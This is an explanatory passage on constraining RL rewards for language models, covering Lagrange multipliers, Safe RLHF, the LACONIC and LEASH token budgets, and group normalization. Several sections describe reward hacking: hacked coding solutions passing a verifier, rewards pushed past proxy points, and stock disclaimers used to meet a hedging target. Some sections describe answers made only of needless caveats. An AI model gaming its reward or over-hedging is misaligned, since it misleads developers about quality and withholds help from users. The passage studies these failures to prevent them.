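With a learned score for open-ended writing, the developer also has to choose a passing mark. An answer just above the mark gets the whole bonus and one just below it gets none, so a small scoring error can matter more than a real difference in quality. A gradual condition, such as multiplying the bonus by a sigmoid of the quality score, avoids this jump but still rewards answers that the scoring model overrates.

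Using two checks with different weaknesses can help. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a program that verifies an answer with a discriminator, a model that judges whether the answer resembles human demonstrations. On a coding version of a number puzzle, the policy could easily get hacked solutions past the verifier, but they were easy for the discriminator to detect. Adding the two scores still gave a hacked solution a positive reward, while multiplying them reduced its reward to zero once the discriminator detected it. On bug fixing, adding and multiplying gave similar results.

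## Constraints enforced with Lagrange multipliers

A developer who adds a bonus chooses its weight and finds out only by training how much of the trait that weight produces. With a constraint, the developer chooses the required level of the trait, such as an average of 2,000 tokens per answer, and the weight is adjusted during training to reach it. This weight is a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the model misses the required level and falls when the model more than meets it.

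### Requiring a level of hedging

Write q for the quality of an answer, t for its hedging score and θ for the required level. The problem is to find the policy π with the highest average quality among those that hedge enough:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[q]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[t]\ge\theta$$

In the thawed-chicken example, answers A, B and C have quality scores of 1.0, 0.7 and 0 and hedging scores of 0.3, 1.0 and 2.0. Suppose the developer requires a mean hedging score of 0.65 and uses no KL penalty. The best policy gives A half the time and B half the time, for an average quality of 0.85. A mixture of 79% A and 21% C would also reach 0.65, but its average quality would be only 0.79. If the developer instead requires every answer to score at least 0.65, A no longer qualifies and the model should always give B.

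The standard way to solve such a problem is to combine the goal and the requirement in one expression, the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}[q]+\lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[t]-\theta)$$

Training changes the policy to make this expression larger and changes the multiplier λ, which cannot be negative, to make it smaller. When hedging falls short of θ, the bracket is negative, so a larger λ makes the expression smaller. After each policy update, training therefore sets

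$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\theta-\mathbb{E}[t])\big)$$

where η is a step size.

At any fixed λ, the term −λθ is the same for every policy. The rest is the average of q + λt, which is the linear bonus with weight λ. So a constraint gives the developer a rule for changing the weight, but the model still gets the same kind of reward.

The table shows what different requirements lead to in the example.

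| Required mean hedging | Best policy | Average quality | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | A | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.65 | Half A, half B | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| 1.0 | B | 0.7 | 0.43 to 0.70 |
| 1.5 | Half B, half C | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Above 2.0 | None meets it | n/a | Rises without limit |

The multiplier λ is the quality lost per unit of hedging at the required level, which is why 0.43 and 0.70 appear again. C, the answer made only of caveats, reappears once the requirement exceeds 1.0. If the requirement is impossible to meet, λ keeps growing and the model ends up giving C every time.

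### Why the multiplier can keep swinging

Knowing the right multiplier in advance would not be enough. At a weight of 0.43, A and B tie, so always giving A, which hedges too little, scores as well as the even mixture. A slightly higher weight makes B the only best answer.

Adjusting the multiplier produces the required mixture only as an average over the training run. Suppose λ starts at zero, η is 0.1, and the policy switches at once to whichever answer scores highest. Each step with A raises λ by 0.035, so after 13 steps λ is 0.455 and the policy switches to B. B hedges more than necessary, so λ drops to 0.42 and the policy switches back to A. From then on it alternates between the two. Half of the answers over the run are B, as required, but each version of the model gives only A or only B, and the developer has to release one version.

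A KL penalty can remove this problem by making the switch gradual, so that the search has a single policy to settle on. With β = 0.1 and the uniform reference model, a fixed multiplier of about 0.40 gives 53% A, 44% B and 2% C, with a mean hedging score of 0.65.

The general theory has the same gap between averages and final results. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) summarizes the standard result that alternating updates converge under a Slater-type condition, which roughly means that some policy must satisfy the constraints by some margin. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2020 proof that bounds the constraint violation for one such method. The bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of updates, so halving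 it takes 16 times as many updates, and the guarantee covers the average over the run. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues also mention their earlier method, ReLOAD, which guarantees that the final policy converges. It uses "optimistic" updates, which extrapolate from recent changes to damp oscillations.

### Proxy points in a small dialogue model

Moskovitz and colleagues wanted to raise each of several rewards only as far as it remained useful. They trained GPT-2, a small model for its time, to write the next line of conversations from DailyDialog, a dataset of human dialogues. One reward was METEOR, which measures how closely the model's line matches the original in words, synonyms and phrasing. The other was 1 if a classifier assigned both lines the same intent, such as informing or asking, and 0 otherwise.

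They also needed a separate measure of quality. Human ratings were too expensive, so they averaged six automatic metrics, three for overlap with the original text and three for diversity. They chose metrics that would eventually get worse as the two rewards rose, and did not intend them as a model of human preferences. The experiment can therefore test whether constraints stop training near the point where these metrics start to get worse, but not whether people would prefer the resulting conversations.

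To find the turning points, they trained models on one reward at a time without a KL penalty. In both cases, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They called each reward's value at that peak its proxy point, because beyond it the reward stops being a useful proxy for quality.

A proxy point measured this way can be wrong when the rewards are correlated. Suppose quality is highest when two scores x and y both equal 1, and falls by the square of each score's distance from 1. Suppose also that training on x alone raises y half as fast, with both starting at zero. Quality during that run is

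$$-(x-1)^2-\left(\frac{x}{2}-1\right)^2$$

which peaks at x = 1.2, because the improvement in y makes up for x having passed its best value. If training on y raises x in the same way, it gives a proxy point of 1.2 too. A developer who then required 1.2 of both scores would overshoot on both.

Moskovitz and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a degree-10 polynomial to the evaluation score as a function of both rewards. They took its highest point, ignoring regions with little data. This peak was a prediction, because no run had reached that combination of rewards, but it gave better thresholds than the two points measured separately. The thresholds in the main experiments were 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

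### Four ways to use the thresholds

They tried four new objectives.

| Method | What training maximizes | Role of the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-SAT | Closeness of each reward to its threshold, with fixed weights | Targets inside the reward |
| µ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model | Each reward must be at least this high |
| All-PPO | Weighted sum of the rewards | Each reward must be at most this high |
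| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model | Each reward must equal this value |

In µ-PPO and ξ-PPO, the KL term becomes the main goal. The policy should move away from the starting model only as far as the thresholds require.

Under an "at least" constraint, a reward can overshoot its threshold because the multiplier cannot be negative. If raising METEOR to 0.23 also raises intent above 0.48, µ-PPO can stop rewarding intent but cannot push it back down. ξ-PPO can make the multiplier negative, which turns the bonus into a penalty. In training, µ-PPO continued past the intent threshold, while ξ-PPO held both rewards close to their targets.

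The details of the implementation probably added to the overshoot. To keep the multipliers from becoming too large, Moskovitz and colleagues passed them through a sigmoid σ and combined the advantages as

$$A=\Big(N-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(\mu_i)\Big)A_0+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(\mu_i)\,A_i$$

Here A₀ is the advantage for the main goal and Aᵢ is the advantage for constraint i. The sigmoid is one half when µᵢ is zero and approaches zero only when µᵢ is very negative, so µ-PPO keeps rewarding intent for some time after the model reaches the threshold. ξ-PPO replaces the sigmoid with tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1.

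µ-PPO and ξ-PPO reached the highest evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. The comparison with ordinary PPO was reasonably fair, since its fixed weights were the best found in ten preliminary runs, the same number that the proxy points had required. When the researchers trained for three times as long, ξ-PPO's score also held up better. Fixed weights chosen for a short run keep pushing the rewards up after the run should have ended.

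All-PPO did worse, which the researchers attribute to instability. Its main goal pushes the rewards up while its constraints hold them down, and in one run they show, the multipliers swung widely. Averaging several runs can hide such swings. They also found it best to update the multipliers with little or no momentum, because momentum kept a multiplier high long after the model had met the constraint.

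The thresholds had to be accurate. With thresholds 10% too low, ξ-PPO improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower score. With thresholds 10% too high, it pushed the rewards past their useful range and also did worse. High thresholds are risky because of how the advantages are calculated. With two constraints, if both constraint weights reach 1, the weight on the KL goal is 2 − 2 = 0, and nothing holds the model near its starting point.

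Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, argue that the method is too cautious when the thresholds are right. It keeps the policy near the initial model, although a reward model may remain reliable for answers that differ greatly from the initial model's but resemble the reward model's training data. Their alternative penalizes tokens that this training data would not support, regardless of how far the policy has moved from the initial model.

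### Searching for thresholds within one run

Finding the proxy points took ten runs of 128,000 steps each, and the final run brought the total to about 1.4 million steps. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore tried to find the points during a single run of 256,000 steps, which took about 20 hours on one GPU, compared with 8 to 10 hours for a 128,000-step run.

The researchers used the Nelder-Mead method, which needs measurements of quality but no gradient. With two rewards, it starts with three pairs of thresholds, which form the corners of a triangle. ξ-PPO trains the model towards each pair, and the researchers measure the resulting evaluation score. The method then replaces the worst corner with a point on the opposite side of the triangle. It takes a longer step if that point scores well and shrinks the triangle if it doesn't.

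This search reached good evaluation scores with less than a fifth of the training steps, but it needed several shortcuts. The first triangle had to lie close to the untrained model's scores, because random thresholds produced impossible combinations, such as a very high METEOR score with very low intent. The model had at most an eighth of the run to reach each pair of thresholds, so a search could test as few as eight pairs. Some searches also stopped at a local peak. The researchers caution that the range of achievable thresholds was small, so the first triangle may already have contained a good pair.

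The search also requires repeated quality measurements. These are easy to get with automatic metrics, but with human raters a developer would have to pause training at every corner. Because the same model trains throughout, its score at a later pair depends partly on its training at earlier pairs.

### Harmlessness as a constraint

Developers can use the same approach for a trait that a model should avoid. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harm, with positive costs for harmful answers and negative costs for harmless ones. They first wrote the constraint as a cost of at most zero for every possible answer, but reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, so they limited the average cost instead. Training then alternated between updating the policy and updating λ.

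Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The multiplier explains only part of this drop, because each round also used newly labelled data and new reward and cost models, and the second and third added new attack prompts. A more direct test compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjusted multiplier, according to GPT-4. A weight between the tested values might have done better, but finding it would have taken more runs.

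A model can satisfy a limit on the average of signed costs and still produce serious failures. Nine harmless answers with a cost of −2 each and one harmful answer with a cost of 10 average −0.8, which satisfies the limit. The researchers could tighten the limit with an adjustable constant, but the harmless answers would still offset the harmful one.

### Token budgets

Constraints suit length well, because a program can measure it exactly and a developer can often work out a budget from computing costs. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, and Li and colleagues, who developed LEASH, both require the average response to stay within a budget of B tokens. For a response of L tokens with task reward r, the Lagrangian gives the reward

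$$r-\lambda\left(\frac{L}{B}-1\right)$$

Neither method uses this reward as it stands, because it has the usual fault of a linear term. While λ is positive, every token saved raises the reward, even in a response that is already well within the budget. Liu and colleagues found that it drove models towards extremely short answers. Both methods therefore charge only for tokens over the budget:

$$r-\lambda\,\max\left(\frac{L}{B}-1,\ 0\right)$$

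They still update λ with the ordinary average, so short responses can balance long ones.

With this change, training no longer solves the original problem exactly. Liu and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, the loss in average reward is at most the budget B divided by the maximum response length. They describe this as close to optimal when the maximum is much larger than the budget. The experiments are much better evidence than the theorem, because the main run used a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of about 4,000, so the guarantee allows a loss of about half the reward.

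Those experiments started from DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The average response on four mathematics tests shrank from 5,176 tokens to 2,462, and accuracy fell from 51.1% to 50.3%. Training with ordinary GRPO, without any length term, gave 48.4% accuracy and an average of 3,484 tokens. Part of the shortening therefore seems to come from training with a 4,000-token maximum.

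Li and colleagues trained the same models with a fixed multiplier to test more directly whether adjusting it helps. Each cell in the table gives average accuracy on four mathematics competitions, then average tokens per response.

| Model and budget | Before training | Fixed multiplier | Adjusted multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, 4,000 tokens | 33.1% / 15,727 | 31.5% / 6,635 | 33.9% / 5,873 |
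| Qwen3 4B, 12,000 tokens | 75.5% / 19,553 | 73.5% / 15,953 | 74.6% / 14,428 |
| Qwen3 4B, 8,000 tokens | 75.5% / 19,553 | 69.9% / 12,072 | 70.1% / 12,042 |

Adjusting the multiplier improved both numbers in the first two rows and made almost no difference in the third. The researchers tried only one fixed value in each case, so a better choice might have closed the gap. Under the tight budget, the 4-billion-parameter model lost more than five points of accuracy with either method.

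On the training problems, the smaller model's responses became shorter than its budget required, falling from about 9,000 tokens to about 2,000, half the budget. The multiplier peaked around step 150 but did not get close to zero until about step 450. The update rule makes this delay likely. With a step size of 0.005, an average of 9,000 tokens raises λ by 0.00625 per step, while an average of 2,000 lowers it by only 0.0025. The penalty therefore lasted long after the model had met the budget, and once it disappeared, the reward favoured longer answers only if they were more often correct.

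A large multiplier can also make a long correct answer worthless. LEASH scores right answers 1 and wrong ones −1, then limits the combined reward to that range. Wrong answers are already at the bottom, so the length penalty affects only correct ones, much like the conditioned length bonus in *GDPO*. But with a budget of 4,000 tokens and λ at 0.3, a correct answer of 31,000 tokens falls all the way to −1 and ties with a wrong one. LACONIC, which scores right answers 1 and wrong ones 0, prevents this with a ceiling on the multiplier:

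$$\Lambda=\frac{B}{L_{\max}-B}$$

At this ceiling, a correct answer of the maximum length scores 0, the same as a wrong answer within the budget. Any shorter correct answer scores higher.

A ceiling on λ would also help in the chicken example. If λ could not exceed 0.6, C would never score highest, however unreasonable the required level of hedging. The model would fail to meet the requirement, and a developer would notice the failure.

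### Whether group normalization cancels the multiplier

LEASH and LACONIC both apply group normalization to the combined reward. When every rollout in a group is correct, normalization cancels the multiplier on the length penalty. If some of those answers exceed the budget, any multiplier above zero therefore gives full pressure towards shorter answers, and only a multiplier of zero removes it. The same happens in LACONIC when every rollout is wrong, but not in LEASH, where every wrong answer scores −1 regardless of length.

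In other groups the multiplier still has some effect. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that its effective size is

$$\tilde\lambda_k=\lambda_k\,\frac{\sigma_{C_k}}{\sigma_S}$$

where σ_{C_k} is the standard deviation of constraint k's cost within the group, and σ_S that of the combined reward. Since σ_S contains every multiplier, changing one of them changes the effective weight of everything else.

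The search for λ can correct some of this distortion because it responds to the actual level of the trait. If normalization only doubled the effect of every multiplier, λ would settle at half its usual value and the model would still meet the requirement. Adjusting λ in this way doesn't work when the pressure is either full or absent.

Girgis and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a grid environment where an agent has to reach a goal and should avoid lava tiles. They first trained the agent with fixed weights. When they normalized the combined reward, a weight of 0.01 on the lava component already reduced lava visits to nearly the minimum, so larger weights had little further effect. When they normalized each component separately before applying the weights, visits fell gradually as the weight increased.

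They then replaced the fixed weights with constraints that allowed violations at a rate of 1%. With the combined reward, violations dropped almost to zero and stayed there even though the learned multipliers were small, and the agent reached its goal less reliably. The way the multipliers are calculated may have contributed. Girgis and colleagues use a softmax, which keeps the multipliers and the weight on the main reward positive and makes them add up to 1, so the constraint penalties never turn off completely. With separate normalization, violations rose to about the permitted level and the agent did better.

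Normalizing the combined reward can also make a multiplier too weak. In a driving simulation with a 3-billion-parameter model, the multiplier for staying on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum of 1, yet the model never met the 99% requirement during training. It kept improving its progress along the route, even though the weight on progress had fallen close to zero. Under the formula, this can happen if progress scores vary much more within a group than violations do. With separate normalization, the model responded quickly to the same multiplier.

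Girgis and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The main goal was a short answer, and the constraints covered correctness, format and whether the answer was a whole number. The table gives accuracy and average token count on the test problems.

| Model | Required accuracy in training | GDPO | Constraints, combined reward normalized | Constraints, separate normalization |
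|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 75% | 62.9% / 297 | 64.0% / 247 | 71.2% / 293 |
| 3B | 90% | 77.0% / 330 | 75.1% / 335 | 80.2% / 350 |
| 7B | 95% | 76.8% / 127 | 73.1% / 120 | 88.7% / 257 |

Constraints with separate normalization gave the highest accuracy of the three at every size. GDPO also normalizes separately, so its lower accuracy suggests that its fixed weights favoured brevity too much, especially in the largest model. The experiment does not show whether better weights would have matched the constraints' accuracy. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, which avoids group normalization, reached 89.1% at the largest size but did worse at the other two.

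Separate normalization does not exactly preserve the original constrained problem, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge. It makes the penalty for a violation differ from prompt to prompt. The multiplier still responds to the real violation rate, so the model can meet the requirement, but it may lose more quality than necessary.

### Choosing and measuring the required level

A required level is often easier to choose than a weight. A developer can understand "99% of answers in the right format" without running an experiment, but a METEOR score of 0.23 means little until someone has measured the quality of outputs with scores near it. Hedging is more like the METEOR score, because nobody knows the right average amount in advance.

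A model may be unable to meet even a clear requirement. Girgis and colleagues set a different accuracy requirement for each model size because a smaller model could not have met the one set for the largest. They warn that when several constraints compete, one that the model cannot satisfy may stop progress on the others. They suggest tightening the required levels gradually during training, but did not test this.

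A model that meets a constraint in training may not meet it on new problems. Girgis and colleagues report that their GSM8K models met the thresholds on the training problems. On the test problems, the models trained with separate normalization fell short by 4 to 10 percentage points, which the researchers call a small shift. The DeepSeek model trained with LEASH also exceeded its length budget, averaging 5,873 tokens on the competition tests against a training budget of 4,000.

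A constraint also permits violations up to its limit. The grid agent used all the violations it was allowed because doing so helped it reach the goal, and Girgis and colleagues count this as a success. That is reasonable for a token budget. But if accuracy is a constraint and brevity is the main goal, a model that is right 98% of the time can improve its score by giving shorter answers, even if its accuracy falls to the required 95%. Girgis and colleagues say they do not regard accuracy above the threshold as worthless, but the Lagrangian assigns it no value.

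Changing the required level cannot fix a faulty measurement. If answer D (A plus a stock disclaimer, with quality 0.9 and hedging 1.0) is also available, the best way to reach a mean hedging score of 0.65 is to give A half the time and D half the time, with an average quality of 0.95 and a multiplier of 0.14. A constraint can be worse than a small bonus here, because a fixed weight of 0.1 would have left A as the best answer, while the multiplier keeps rising until the model reaches the required mean, and adding the disclaimer is the way to do so that loses the least quality.

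An average can also hide where the model shortened its responses. Liu and colleagues set their budget for the average response so that hard problems could use more tokens than easy ones. Hard problems did use more, but training shortened responses by about half on both AIME, which had the longest responses, and MATH, which had the shortest. Accuracy hardly changed on MATH but fell from 38.8% to 34.8% on AIME. AIME is a small test, so the drop is uncertain, but an average loss of less than one point over all four tests would hide it.

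A developer could give each kind of question its own requirement and multiplier. Extra caveats on questions about chicken could then not make up for missing caveats on questions about medicines, or the reverse, but the developer would have to find a suitable level of hedging for every kind of question. To control individual answers, a developer can count failures instead of averaging scores, as Girgis and colleagues do. Requiring that at most 1% of answers score below 0.65 on hedging would make the model give B 99% of the time and A the rest, which is close to what a requirement on every answer would produce. It would also impose B's unnecessary caveats on nearly everyone who asked about the chicken.
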